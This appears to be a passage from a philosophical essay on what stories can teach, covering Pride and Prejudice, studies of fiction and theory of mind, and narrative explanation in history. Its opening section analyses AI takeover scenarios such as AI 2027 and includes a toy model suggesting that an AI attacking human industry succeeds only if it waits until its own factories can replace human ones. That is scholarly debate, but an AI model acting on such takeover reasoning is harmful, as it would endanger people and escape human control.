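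Jake Steckler (2026) makes a related objection in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*. He agrees that AI agents breaking out of test environments are a serious concern, but he thinks seizing military power is much harder than it appears in takeover stories. He adds that national security professionals are likely to dismiss such stories, which could mean they know more about armies or that they underrate AI.

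An online model called *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?* turns part of the dispute about logistics into three equations. H is the capacity of human industry, M that of industry run by machines, and C the amount of working computer hardware:

dH/dt = r_H · H · (1 − H) − D(M) · H

dM/dt = r_M · C · S(H, M) · (1 − M) − δ_M · M

dC/dt = r_C · (S(H, M) − C)

Human industry grows back toward full capacity, but the AI's attacks, D, reduce it. Machine industry grows faster when the AI has more computers, C, and more industrial support, S, and it wears out at the rate δ_M. The number of working computers drifts toward the level that S can sustain. If an attack on human industry permanently halves S, C eventually halves too, and new machine construction, which depends on C multiplied by S, falls to a quarter of what it was. An AI that attacks too early may therefore destroy the industry that keeps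 it running, but it may survive if it waits until its own factories can replace human ones.

The parameter values are illustrative and the model leaves out detection, so it can't show whether *AI 2027* is realistic. But if Ruth, who thinks a takeover is 30% likely, accepted the same equations as Karl, each could enter their own values. They might find that they disagree mainly about how fast machines can build factories, which is easier to investigate than whether the ending feels believable.

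### What resistance is evidence of

Readers like Kaveh may resist a story because it is missing something, because they lack some knowledge, or only because their worldview differs from the writers'. These three causes can feel the same to the reader.

A gap in the story should trouble even people who have no belief that conflicts with it. Anna Mahtani argues in *Imaginative resistance without conflict* (2012) that readers can resist a claim in a story without holding a conflicting belief. In her example, a character, Lucy, does something morally ambiguous and the author declares it right. Readers don't think Lucy was wrong, but they still resist the verdict. To look for a gap in *AI 2027*, researchers could ask people who already expect a takeover to write down how the AI made the pathogens and why no hospital noticed them. If even these readers can't find a workable answer, the story probably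 lacks something it needs, but if they find several, the missing detail hardly matters.

When a reader resists a story because he lacks knowledge, a fact from a source he already trusts should remove the resistance. In 1935, most readers would have balked at a story in which one bomb destroys a city. A few years later, a physicist could have helped them by explaining nuclear fission. Karl might change his mind about the laboratory if an epidemiologist he respects told him how long a virus that causes no symptoms could spread unnoticed, though she might instead confirm his doubts.

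Changing one element of the story can show what a reader is resisting. The philosopher Adriana Clavel-Vazquez argues that audiences warm to wicked heroes like Walter White in *Breaking Bad* but seldom to equally wicked heroines, because of sexist expectations. Researchers could similarly replace Consensus-1 with a hostile country that has the same factories and weapons and whose victims trust it just as much. A reader who then finds the attack believable was not troubled by the logistics. If Kaveh doubts the attack for the reasons he gives, he should still doubt it after the change.

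Resistance is evidence against a story's events only if the reader feels it more often about things that could not happen than about things that could. Suppose Karl reads unfamiliar past plans for wars and secret weapons programs without being told which worked and which failed. If he balks at 80% of the failures and 40% of the successes, his resistance has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of failure. If he balks at 80% of both, the ratio is 1, and his difficulty in imagining a takeover by a superintelligence is not evidence about whether it could happen. The test would be imperfect because none of the plans came from a superintelligence.

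When neither a fuller story nor an agreed fact helps, the remaining difference is between worldviews. Ruth and Karl might agree on how fast factories can be built and how hospitals detect new diseases, yet Karl might still be unable to imagine that officials would keep trusting the AI. More detail in *AI 2027* could not help him, because he and Ruth disagree about how governments behave. It would be more useful for them to look at how officials have treated warnings about other systems that those officials depended on.

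## Whether fiction can give knowledge

Many people would say they have learned how others behave from novels as well as from real cases. Cognitivism about fiction is the view that fiction can give readers knowledge and that this is part of its value. Gibson (2008), in *Cognitivism and the Arts*, describes it as a family of positions. The claim about knowledge could be true without the claim about value, since a novel might teach its readers something without being better literature for it. Only the claim about knowledge matters to whether stories can be evidence.

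Skeptics argue that the general truths people draw from fiction are banal, that invented cases prove nothing, that novelists offer no arguments, and that literature does not aim at truth. The philosopher Gregory Currie adds that when readers feel they have learned something, the feeling is weak evidence that they have.

Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813) is a good test of these claims. Elizabeth Bennet, who is proud of her judgment of character, overhears the rich Mr. Darcy refusing to dance with her. She then believes George Wickham, a charming officer who says that Darcy cheated him out of a post in the church. When Darcy proposes, she angrily refuses him. He answers in a letter that Wickham gave up the post for £3,000 and later tried to elope with Darcy's fifteen-year-old sister for her fortune. Elizabeth reconsiders everything she has seen of the two men, realizes she misjudged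 them, and eventually marries Darcy.

### Banal truths

In a 1992 paper, *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art*, Jerome Stolnitz compared the truths people find in art with the inverse square law, the date of Caesar's assassination, and the everyday knowledge that summer is warmer than winter. He looked for a comparable truth in *Pride and Prejudice*. His first candidate was that pride and prejudice kept two attractive people apart in Regency Hertfordshire, but that only summarizes the plot. Without the setting, it becomes "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart". This version leaves out the manners and neighbors that explain why Elizabeth and Darcy act as they do. It also doesn't specify whether it covers all attractive people, most of them or only some, and people could know that it is true of some without reading Austen.

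Stolnitz also complained that no truths are peculiar to art. In *Literature and Truth*, Vidmar (2019) answers with Noël Carroll's comparison to newspapers. People learn many things from newspapers, and nobody thinks there has to be a special kind of newspaper truth. That seems right, but what people learn from novels could still be banal.

Martha Nussbaum's *Love's Knowledge* (1990) suggests a better reply to the charge of banality. She argues that much moral knowledge consists in perceiving what matters in a particular situation, which general principles can't do for us. Elizabeth would have agreed with Stolnitz's sentence on the evening she believed Wickham, but she failed to notice that it applied to her. After reading Darcy's letter, she sees how odd it was for Wickham to tell such a story to a woman he had just met. She also remembers that he boasted he would never avoid Darcy and then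 stayed away from a ball where Darcy would be.

Many first-time readers of *Pride and Prejudice* miss the same clues in Wickham's conversation that Elizabeth misses. Such a reader has learned something true about herself, because she really made the mistake, even though Wickham is fictional. She can confirm it by rereading the earlier chapter. But Austen arranged the clues to be easy to miss, so the reader can't tell from this mistake how often she misjudges real people.

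It also does not follow that she will judge the next person better. James Harold points out that literature can generate false beliefs and make people's moral thinking worse. A reader of *Pride and Prejudice* might learn to distrust charming men and make excuses for rude ones, which would be a mistake if most rude men are no better than they seem. Whether novels improve moral perception therefore depends on what their readers later do, which philosophers cannot find out by interpreting the novels.

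### Invented cases

Austen could have kept the first half of the novel and made Darcy guilty of everything Wickham alleged. A reader might wonder whether proud, rude men usually prove to be honorable. Austen could have written the same ending just as easily whether 80% or 20% of them did, so the ending has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two possibilities. The novel is even weaker evidence than the story of the patient whom a journalist found by searching a million records, because that patient is real.

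Vidmar replies that many novelists report what they have seen. She compares realist writers, who often do research, to informants, and says readers can sensibly rely on those who are sincere and reliable. She accepts that novelists, unlike ordinary informants, have no obligation to tell the truth, so readers have to judge which ones to trust. For example, she thinks a glance is enough to tell Henry James from the romance novelist Danielle Steel. However, the readers with the most to learn about a subject may be unable to tell a well-informed novelist from a merely skillful one, because they know little about it.

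How much we can learn from part of a novel depends partly on whether the author was free to change it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, the Bennet daughters will lose their home when their father dies because an entail, a legal restriction on inheritance, passes the estate to a male cousin. Austen's first readers lived under those laws, and many would have seen an impossible inheritance as a mistake. The entail is therefore fairly good evidence about English property law. But no reader could have found a mistake in her account of Darcy's character, because she made him up. Her general reliability is therefore a much better reason to trust the story's background than its outcome.

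The philosopher Catherine Elgin replies differently, comparing fictions to samples, such as the swatch of cloth that a tailor shows a customer. The swatch displays the cloth's color and weave even though the tailor chose where to cut it. Scientists also create artificial conditions in a laboratory to show one feature clearly. In the same way, *Pride and Prejudice* displays how a first impression can distort everything a person learns afterwards. Once Elizabeth dislikes Darcy, she interprets even his silence as contempt. A reader who has seen this pattern clearly in fiction may be able to recognize it in real life.

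I think this reply works for recognizing a pattern, but a swatch cannot show how much of the cloth in the shop looks like it. To find out how common Darcys are, the reader has to turn to people she knows, and the novel may bias which of them she remembers. Suppose she has got to know 20 people who were rude to her at first, and 6 of them (30%) turned out to be kind. Having just read about Darcy, she recalls 5 of the 6 kind people but only 5 of the 14 unkind ones, and concludes that half of rude people are kind underneath. Her evidence now comes from real people, but Austen's choice of case has affected which of them she considers. To correct for this, she would have to list everyone who had been rude to her before asking how each turned out.

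### Fictions as thought experiments

Novelists seldom argue for anything, and skeptics count this against them. Carroll answers that philosophers often use invented cases, and that if a philosopher can teach something by describing an imaginary situation, a novelist should be able to too.

Galileo's thought experiment about falling bodies shows what this comparison requires. Aristotle's followers held that heavier bodies fall faster. Galileo asked them to imagine tying a light stone to a heavy one. By their view, the light stone should slow the heavy one, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should also fall faster. Anyone who accepts the premises can work out this contradiction without trusting Galileo about how real stones fell.

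In ethics, a philosopher usually describes a case and leaves the verdict to the reader, while a novelist normally also decides what happens next. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, Elizabeth Bennet's friend Charlotte Lucas is sensible, 27 years old and without money. She accepts a proposal from the pompous Mr. Collins, telling Elizabeth, "I ask only a comfortable home". When Elizabeth visits, Charlotte seems content. She encourages her husband to work in the garden and has chosen a sitting room at the back of the house, where he is less likely to join her.

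Charlotte counts against the claim that a sensible woman must be miserable with a foolish husband only if the reader independently judges that a real woman like her could be content in such a marriage. Charlotte's own contentment is not enough, because Austen invented it. The novel helps the reader judge by suggesting how Charlotte might manage, and the reader can compare details such as the back sitting room with what they know of marriage.

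Currie, in *Book Symposium*, says the comparison with good thought experiments "breaks down under pressure". Peter Lamarque, in a review of Currie's *Imagining and Knowing* (2020), explains that Currie's main objections are the complexity of literary stories and the importance of their style. Galileo's argument works equally well in a clumsy paraphrase, but it is much less clear that readers would judge Charlotte the same way if they read only a paraphrase. Austen makes Collins ridiculous largely through his long, servile speeches. If a summary describes him only as a clergyman with a steady income who will one day inherit an estate, Charlotte's decision looks quite different.

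The complexity of stories causes a related problem. A good experimenter changes one thing at a time, but Darcy is honorable, handsome and extremely rich, so a reader who approves of Elizabeth's change of heart can't easily tell how much his £10,000 a year contributed to that approval. The reader could imagine the story again with a poor Darcy, but then she would be conducting her own thought experiment with Austen's characters.

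The extra detail also has an advantage, because people fill the gaps in a short example with whatever suits them. If a philosopher writes only that "a woman marries for money", one reader may imagine a schemer and another a woman with no alternative. Austen's readers share more of the facts, so the novel is a better starting point for discussion, even if it is a poorer test of a general claim.

### When the reader rejects the premises

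Galileo could use his argument against people who disagreed with him because he started from their premise that heavier bodies fall faster. An Aristotelian who followed the reasoning found a problem within his own view. A thought experiment that starts from the author's premises can't do this for a reader who rejects them.

Suppose two readers disagree about whether Charlotte should have refused Collins. Anna thinks that marriage is mainly a bond of affection, while Bela thinks it is mainly a partnership for running a household. The case for refusing him could go as follows:

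1. Charlotte will never respect Collins.
2. A woman who cannot respect her husband will be unhappy, however comfortable she is.
3. Charlotte would not be unhappy if she stayed single.
4. She should choose a life in which she would not be unhappy over one in which she would be.

If these are all true, she should refuse him. For any argument in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, the conclusion can't be more doubtful than the premises' doubts added together:

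P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − [(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − Pₙ)]

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the probabilities of the premises. If Anna gives each of the four premises a probability of 95%, her doubts add up to 20%, so she should be at least 80% confident that Charlotte ought to refuse. Bela gives the second premise only 20% but agrees with Anna about the others. His doubts add up to 95%, so he need only be at least 5% confident in the conclusion. Both have followed the argument correctly. Bela could still have other reasons to think that Charlotte should refuse, but this argument gives him almost no support for that conclusion.

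However, the argument has some use for Bela. He can see that the conclusion follows and that he disagrees with the second premise. The third premise is largely a historical question about how unmarried women without money lived around 1813, so he and Anna could look for an answer in letters and household accounts. Austen's novel can help them separate such factual questions from their dispute about marriage, though it doesn't settle that dispute.

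The story may also reveal a tension in Bela's own views. If he would hate to see his daughter marry someone like Collins, even for a good home, he may care about respect more than he thought. His reaction is real, and it gives him a reason to reconsider without accepting Anna's premises. He should also check whether he is reacting to the lack of respect or just to Austen's jokes about Collins. But if he would be delighted with such a match, the novel has revealed no tension, and Anna can't create one by insisting on how sad she finds Charlotte's life.

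### Whether literature aims at truth

Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen argued in *Truth, Fiction, and Literature* (1994) that literary critics care more about how well a work develops its theme than about whether the theme is true. If one novel's theme is that hope springs eternal and another's is that hopelessness prevails, a critic decides whether the novels are good without asking psychologists which theme is true.

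Currie finds this view very implausible and thinks truth contributes to literary value. But even if Lamarque and Olsen are right about critics, readers might still be able to learn from novels. Historians can learn what people ate by reading old shopping lists, even though nobody wrote those lists to inform historians.

A more serious worry is that false ideas will remain in literature if nobody checks them. Lamarque reports that Currie partly agrees. Authors seldom state their views on love precisely enough for anyone to refute them, and critics who praise an author's psychological insight rarely argue that the insight is correct. Vidmar points out that critics do fault novels for shallow psychology or a crude picture of society. But a critic can reject a character as shallow without knowing how real people behave, so such criticism is a weak test of truth.

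Brian Boyd objects in *Learning from Fiction?* that Currie underrates the imagination and misunderstands science, since scientists also make bold guesses and later discoveries often overturn their results. Boyd is right that an idea can be valuable before anyone has confirmed it. But later discoveries can overturn a scientific theory only because scientists have ways of finding out that it is wrong. Novelists who disagree about love usually have no comparable way to find out who is wrong.

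### The feeling of having learned

Readers often finish a novel sure that they understand people better. Currie suggests that readers, who already pretend that Elizabeth exists, may also be pretending to learn about life from her, often without fully realizing it. Jens Kjeldgaard-Christiansen, in another review of the book, answers that readers may still really learn something within a pretense. For example, a pilot in a flight simulator is only pretending to land, but she may really be learning how to do it.

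We know that flight simulators work because instructors can watch pilots land real planes afterwards. Currie objects more generally that people who claim to learn from fiction rarely have this kind of evidence. A feeling of insight can't replace it unless readers have that feeling more often after accurate stories than after misleading ones. There is reason to doubt that they do, since people also confidently pick up false facts from fiction.

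Currie applies the same test to claims that a novel can show what an experience is like, such as being in prison. A reader imagines something, but he sees no evidence about how closely it resembles what prisoners feel. The reader has to build the experience from her own memories, perhaps of a locked room or a long illness, and a gifted writer can make the result feel complete even if something important is missing.

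The best reply is that some experiences are combinations of familiar ones. Most adults have been ashamed of misjudging someone, so they can draw on that to imagine Elizabeth's feelings when she says, "Till this moment I never knew myself". Fewer modern readers know what it is like to have marriage as their only realistic chance of a secure home. To test whether fiction can teach people about an unfamiliar experience, such as prison, researchers could ask former prisoners how they reacted to particular events, and then have other people predict the answers. If readers of a prison novel predicted better than readers of a factual summary, the novel would have taught them something about the experience. Former prisoners could also say what a novelist got wrong, although they may well disagree with each other.

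### Reading fiction and understanding other minds

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether fiction improves theory of mind, or mentalizing, which is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported in *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (2013) that reading a single short text could improve it. They expected literary fiction to work better than popular fiction because its characters are more complicated, so readers have to work harder to understand them.

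In four of their five experiments, Kidd and Castano compared people who read one of three literary texts with people who read one of three popular ones. In the largest experiment, the literary texts included a story by Alice Munro and the popular ones a detective story by Dashiell Hammett. Participants then took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which they looked at 36 photographs of actors' eyes and chose which of four words best described the emotion in each. After adjusting for differences such as age and education, Kidd and Castano found that the literary readers scored 1.25 points higher on average.

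Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, formally analyzed the pattern of results in the four comparisons and concluded that they had little or no value as evidence. If the type of fiction made no difference, results at least as large as these would occur by chance about 6%, 5%, 4% and 1% of the time. If the effect were real and the samples were large enough, some of these percentages should usually be much smaller.

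Three research groups then tried to repeat the finding with 792 people. *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero and colleagues, 2016) reports that they found no significant advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction, nonfiction or no reading. Kidd and Castano objected that some participants had gone through the texts too quickly to have read them. When they removed these people, along with others who had skipped a test of familiarity with authors, readers of literary fiction scored higher than readers of popular fiction. Panero's team replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves...* that the reanalysis still did not reproduce the full pattern of the original results. According to Science in the Classroom's *A point to reading*, a large project that repeated 21 social science experiments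 also failed to reproduce the effect.

In van Kuijk and colleagues' own replication, with 393 people, literary readers scored 1.46 points higher than popular readers when the team excluded anyone who averaged less than 30 seconds per page. Their earlier analysis of the same data had found no effect. It used somewhat different rules, mainly excluding anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on any single page. The team thinks this stricter rule is arguably better, because someone who rushes through a page has not read the whole text carefully. When they combined six experiments, including the originals, the average advantage for literary readers was 0.79 points, with plausible values from −0.06 to 1.66.

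Larger reviews, which don't distinguish literary from popular fiction, have found a small benefit. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, combined 14 experiments and estimated an improvement of 0.15 to 0.16 standard deviations over reading nonfiction or nothing. Currie, who had called for better evidence, worked with Wimmer and others on *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (2024), which combined 70 experiments on a wider range of abilities. They found an average benefit of 0.14 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 56% of it.

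| Experiments included | Average effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Effects on empathy | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Effects on mentalizing | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Effects on knowledge | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| Effects on moral thinking | 0.08 | −0.03 to 0.18 |
| Fiction compared with nonfiction | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Published experiments | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
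| Unpublished experiments | 0.04 | −0.11 to 0.18 |

The gap between published and unpublished experiments fell just short of statistical significance, but it suggests that 0.14 may be too high. Most of the experiments were also small. A typical one had about 50 people in each group, which gave it only an 11% chance of detecting an average-sized effect.

The newest review, Liu's *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (2026), gives a higher estimate of 0.27 for theory of mind and related skills. I would put more weight on Wimmer and colleagues' figure. Liu's whole meta-analysis drew on only 12 studies, all from peer-reviewed journals, so it left out the unpublished work in which Wimmer and colleagues found almost no effect. Unlike Wimmer and colleagues, Liu also did not register the plan for the review in advance.

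Any benefit may be temporary. Longer reading assignments did not have larger effects, and Wimmer and colleagues suggest that a story may just warm up people's social skills for the next task. *Reading about minds* points out that most theories predict improvement through repeated reading, which an experiment with one short text can't test. People who have read more fiction over their lives tend to score slightly better on mentalizing (a correlation of 0.09), but the link with verbal ability is much stronger (0.43). People who are good with words may read more novels. Verbal ability also affects scores on the eyes test, since participants have to know what the emotion words mean.

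None of these experiments shows that readers acquired true beliefs from a story. Naming the emotion in a photograph is a skill, and a person can improve at it while holding false beliefs about human nature. Currie worries in particular that novels make other minds look easier to read than they are. Austen's narrator can tell us that Darcy has begun to admire Elizabeth, but with real people we have to infer such feelings from what they say and do. Experimenters could test Currie's worry by asking participants how sure they are of each answer. If fiction made them more confident without making them more accurate, it would have left them worse at knowing when to trust their judgment.

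### What a story can deliver and how to check it

The debate over cognitivism is easier to follow if we separate the things a reader might take from a story, because each has to be checked in a different way.

| What the reader takes from the story | Example from *Pride and Prejudice* | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | An English estate could pass to a cousin instead of the owner's daughters | Look at legal records from the period |
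| A possibility | A sensible woman could be content with a foolish husband | Find a real case, or ask whether each step could happen |
| A concept | A first impression that distorts all later evidence | See whether people can identify it in real cases and whether it helps them predict anything |
| An experience | What it is like to discover that one has been unjust | Ask people who have been through it |
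| An attitude | Sympathy for Wickham | Check the beliefs it depends on, and see whether it survives a plainer telling |

Readers with different worldviews can check a story's facts as long as they trust the same records. One well-documented case is enough to show that something is possible, even to someone who thought it could never happen. Without a real case, they have to judge whether each step of the story could happen, and their worldviews may lead them to different answers.

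A concept is neither true nor false, so a reader can accept it without accepting the author's view of the world. Someone who thinks that first impressions are usually right can still learn to recognize the exceptions. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that a pattern is common because it is easy to recognize. Even an accurate account of an experience does not settle what to do about it. Bela could learn exactly how it feels to live with a husband like Collins and still think that the marriage is worth it for a secure home.

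Attitudes are the hardest to check because an attitude such as sympathy is not a claim about the world, though it often depends on one. Elizabeth feels sorry for Wickham because she believes that Darcy cheated him. In his letter, Darcy names a witness, his cousin Colonel Fitzwilliam, who knows the details and is staying nearby. Elizabeth almost goes to ask him but decides not to, partly because she realizes that Darcy would hardly have named a witness who would contradict him.

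## Narrative explanation in history and the coherence a story imposes

Darcy names a witness, which gives Elizabeth a way to check his story without relying on his word. Historians can often check stories in the same way, using the letters, accounts and ruins that past events left behind. But two historians may agree about every event and still disagree about how the events are connected. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether telling events as a story explains them or only makes them feel connected.

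### Hempel's demand for laws

The philosopher Carl Hempel set off the modern debate in 1942 with a paper called "The Function of General Laws in History". According to *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), he held that all scientific explanations have the same logical structure, in history as in physics. To explain an event is to derive it from particular facts and general laws:

C₁, C₂, … Cₙ (particular facts)

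L₁, L₂, … Lₘ (general laws)

Therefore, E (the event)

One of Hempel's examples was a car radiator that cracks on a cold night. The explanation combines facts, including the water in the radiator and the drop in temperature, with laws about how water behaves when it freezes. Anyone who had known all this the evening before could have predicted the crack. Hempel also allowed laws that make an event only probable.

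Historians almost never explain events by deriving them from general laws. A historian might say that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought and sandstorms had ruined their land. Hempel thought this explanation relies on an unstated generalization, for example that people tend to move where living conditions are better. Nobody can make that generalization precise enough to derive the migration from it, so he called the historian's account an explanation sketch, a vague indication of the relevant laws and conditions that further research has to fill out. An appeal to a nation's destiny doesn't qualify as a sketch because it gives researchers nothing to look for.

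Other philosophers replied that historians explain an event by telling how one thing led to another. W. B. Gallie, whose view Velleman describes, compared following a history to watching a cricket match. The spectators know from the start that the county team will win, lose or draw, but not which. They understand the result because they have followed the match through all its chance events, and they don't need a law that predicts it.

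Louis Mink, another philosopher of history, argued that laws seldom cover what historians want to explain. In an example that *What did Danto show?* quotes, we may be able to predict that a famine will make people migrate, but not how many will go, when they will leave or where they will end up. A historian of the Dust Bowl wants to know those details.

Neither reply shows that historians can do without generalizations. The spectator who understands why a dropped catch cost the team the match knows what good batsmen usually do with a second chance. Even Arthur Danto, a major theorist of historical narrative, did not reject Hempel's model. According to *Acts, Events, and Stories*, he thought narrative explanations and explanations by laws were logically compatible, although they organize events in very different ways.

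### Narrative sentences

Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens and writes it all down. In May 1618, Protestant nobles threw two Catholic governors out of a castle window in Prague. The Chronicler would record the fall and everything the nobles were thinking, but could not write, "The Thirty Years War has begun," because nobody yet knew that the fighting would last until 1648. Similarly, the Chronicler could record Isaac Newton's birth, but not as the birth of a famous scientist.

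Danto used the term "narrative sentence" for a description of an event that refers to later events. Historians use such sentences constantly, as when they write that a battle was a turning point or that one thinker anticipated another. A perfect record of each moment as it happened would therefore still not be a history. Nor can anyone describe an event completely, since later events may always give it a new description, as the Second World War did when it made the war of 1914 to 1918 the First World War.

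Hindsight can also add to knowledge by supplying an idea that earlier observers lacked. In 1831, Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left all around them. *What did Danto show?* distinguishes this case from that of the Thirty Years' War. Darwin lacked only the idea that would have let him recognize the signs of the glacier, whereas even a perfect observer in 1618 could not have seen how long the war would last, because its length was not yet settled.

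A narrative sentence can be true, as "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" is. The later battles that make it true are as real as the fall from the window in Prague that year. Calling the fall a turning point is a stronger claim, because it implies that events would have gone differently without it.

### The charge that stories add coherence

Mink thought narrative form adds something the events never had. His slogan was that "stories are not lived but told". Van den Akker explains in *Knowledge and Narrative* (2025) that Mink's reason was that battles are decisive, and plans miscarry, only in retrospect. A soldier in a decisive battle experiences the noise and the fear, but not the battle's decisiveness.

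Van den Akker's examples show how much of a history can depend on its form. José Carlos de la Puente Luna has written about Andean people who sailed to the Spanish court from the sixteenth century onward to seek justice and rewards, and he treats the voyages of that period as the beginning of the modern era. Timothy Brook places the dawn of the global world in the seventeenth century, using Vermeer's paintings to introduce its trade. Van den Akker says that no trained historian would look for evidence that one of them has the wrong century, because where an era begins depends on the narrative and not on a further fact. Historians can use documents to establish that the Andeans sailed and what they asked for, but not that the voyages were a beginning.

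The historian Hayden White made the best-known version of the charge that stories impose coherence on the past. In *Metahistory*, White (1973) points out that a king's death can begin one story, end another and be a passing event in a third. He adds that historians give the whole series of events one of a few familiar plots. In a romance, the hero triumphs over the world; in a comedy, opposing forces are reconciled; in a tragedy, someone falls and the survivors learn the limits they live under; and in a satire, human effort proves inadequate. White classes Jules Michelet's histories as romances and Alexis de Tocqueville's as tragedies, although both men wrote about the French Revolution. He concludes that new data cannot refute such works, and that the best grounds for choosing between them are "aesthetic or moral".

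White's conclusion, which would leave readers with different worldviews only their tastes to compare, is plausible for the mood of a history and for where it begins and ends, but not for its claims about causes. He also says that a historian's events, unlike a novelist's, exist outside the writer's mind, and this gives readers more grounds for judging a history than he allows. Tocqueville, for example, claimed that the Revolution completed a centralization of power that the kings had begun, and he supported this partly with files from the old royal administration. If other files had shown that the king's officials had little power in the provinces, they would have weakened his account whether he had written it as a tragedy or a comedy.

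Velleman warns that readers can mistake a story's emotional resolution for an explanation. He traces that resolution to a natural order among emotions. Fear and hope tend to come early because they lead to action or anticipate an outcome. Grief and gratification tend to come last because they respond to something final and leave little to do. A story leads its audience from the first kind of emotion to the second, and the last emotion takes in everything before it, as grief at a tragic ending includes the hopes the story raised.

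The critic Frank Kermode used a ticking clock to illustrate how people impose the shape of a story. They hear "tick-tock", with a beginning and an end, although they supply the difference between the sounds themselves. Similarly, a peace treaty can make a satisfying last chapter for the history of a war without explaining why either side stopped fighting.

### Three replies

David Carr replies to Mink that people do live stories. Someone building a house remembers how she started and looks ahead to moving in, so her work already has a beginning, a middle and an end. Carr thinks we constantly try to see our own actions as a storyteller would, and that communities do the same. So a historian refines a story that the people in it were already telling.

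Van den Akker objects that people can't see their actions in light of consequences that haven't happened yet. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hurries to fetch weapons and leaves the storeroom door open, which allows his enemies to arm themselves. The poet can describe him as arming his enemies, but Telemachus could not have described himself that way as he ran out. Carr's reply therefore works best for the history of a plan, such as the building of a cathedral, and less well for wars and revolutions, which often turn out in ways nobody intended.

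Noël Carroll argues that any narrative requires a causal link, in which the earlier event is necessary, in the circumstances, for the later one, and that historians find these links rather than add them. He also rejects White's view that histories are partly fictional because historians select events and take a point of view. Nobody could write a history without selecting events or taking a point of view, and a selective account can still be true.

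Velleman thinks Carroll refuted White, but he notes that if a story explains events only by giving their causes, a plain list of the same causes would explain them just as well. Readers can therefore test a history by rewriting it as a list of causal claims, with the evidence for each. Anything that seemed to be explained in the story but not in the list probably owed its appeal to the narrative form.

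Paul Roth and John Beatty (2024) argue that in some cases a list could not replace the story. Their argument, which *What did Danto show?* quotes and criticizes, starts from events whose role as causes is not settled until later. In 1618, it was not yet settled that the fall from the window would help cause a thirty-year war. Similarly, when a population of animals splits in two, it is not settled for many generations whether a new species began with the split. Roth and Beatty hold that no one can ask about such an event's causal role until someone has described it in light of what followed, and that only a narrative can provide this description.

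*What did Danto show?* accepts that the description must come later, but not that it has to be a narrative. The philosopher James Woodward holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Looking back, we can apply this to Prague without telling a story, by asking whether there would have been such a war if the nobles had left the governors alone. This objection seems right, since Roth and Beatty show that some explanations need hindsight, but not that they need a plot.

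Woodward's question also helps with a difficulty that Roth (2017) raises about narrative explanations. An argument has a logical form, so a critic can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Narratives appear to have no such form, which makes it hard to say what connects the story to the event it explains, or how strong that connection is. But a critic can ask at each step of a narrative whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one.

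### How an ending changes the way people see the evidence

Knowing how events turned out seems to distort people's judgment of what came before. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments on this hindsight bias. People read about an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read no ending, and four other groups each read a different one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. Everyone then judged how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the passage.

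People gave a higher probability to whichever ending they had read. Those who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%, one of the larger differences. The groups read different endings, so most of the endings were false, but these had the same kind of effect as true ones. The ending also changed which facts people considered relevant. In later experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated the probability they would have given it without knowing it, as well as the probability others had given it.

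Raising one's estimate somewhat after learning the outcome can be reasonable, because probable things happen more often than improbable ones. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the British had a 30% chance or a 60% chance of winning, for an overall estimate of 45%. If she learns that they won, then by Bayes' rule she should raise the probability that their chance was 60% from one half to two thirds, which brings her overall estimate to 50%. Hindsight bias is any increase beyond this, together with the failure to notice how much one's view has changed.

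FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's experiments, two of which failed. Seda and colleagues, who ran one of the failed replications in 2025, concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. The successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the second experiment, which tested what people think they would have said. The bias is probably real, but the size of the original differences is uncertain.

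Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988) tested how the order of evidence affects verdicts. They played 130 students a summary of a murder trial in which the defendant had stabbed a man after a quarrel and claimed self-defense. All the students heard the same evidence, but each side's evidence came either in story order, following the events as they happened, or in witness order, with each witness's testimony given all at once and the events coming out piecemeal.

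| Prosecution's evidence | Defense's evidence | Students who voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

Lawyers can put their evidence in story order whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the order has a likelihood ratio of 1. Yet the order made a difference of 47 percentage points. Each group had only about 32 students, and they did not deliberate as a jury would, so the difference may be smaller in a real courtroom.

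The result fits Velleman's warning about stories in court, but does not show that emotional resolution was the cause. Pennington and Hastie explain it differently: jurors try to work out a causal story from the evidence, and story order makes this easier. Some students may therefore have noticed real connections that others missed. Even so, a defendant should not be more likely to go to prison because only the prosecution's connections were easy to see. When both sides used the same order, the rate of guilty verdicts was nearly the same whichever order they used. This suggests that the remedy for a one-sided story is to hear the other side's evidence in the same form.

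### Stories without a record

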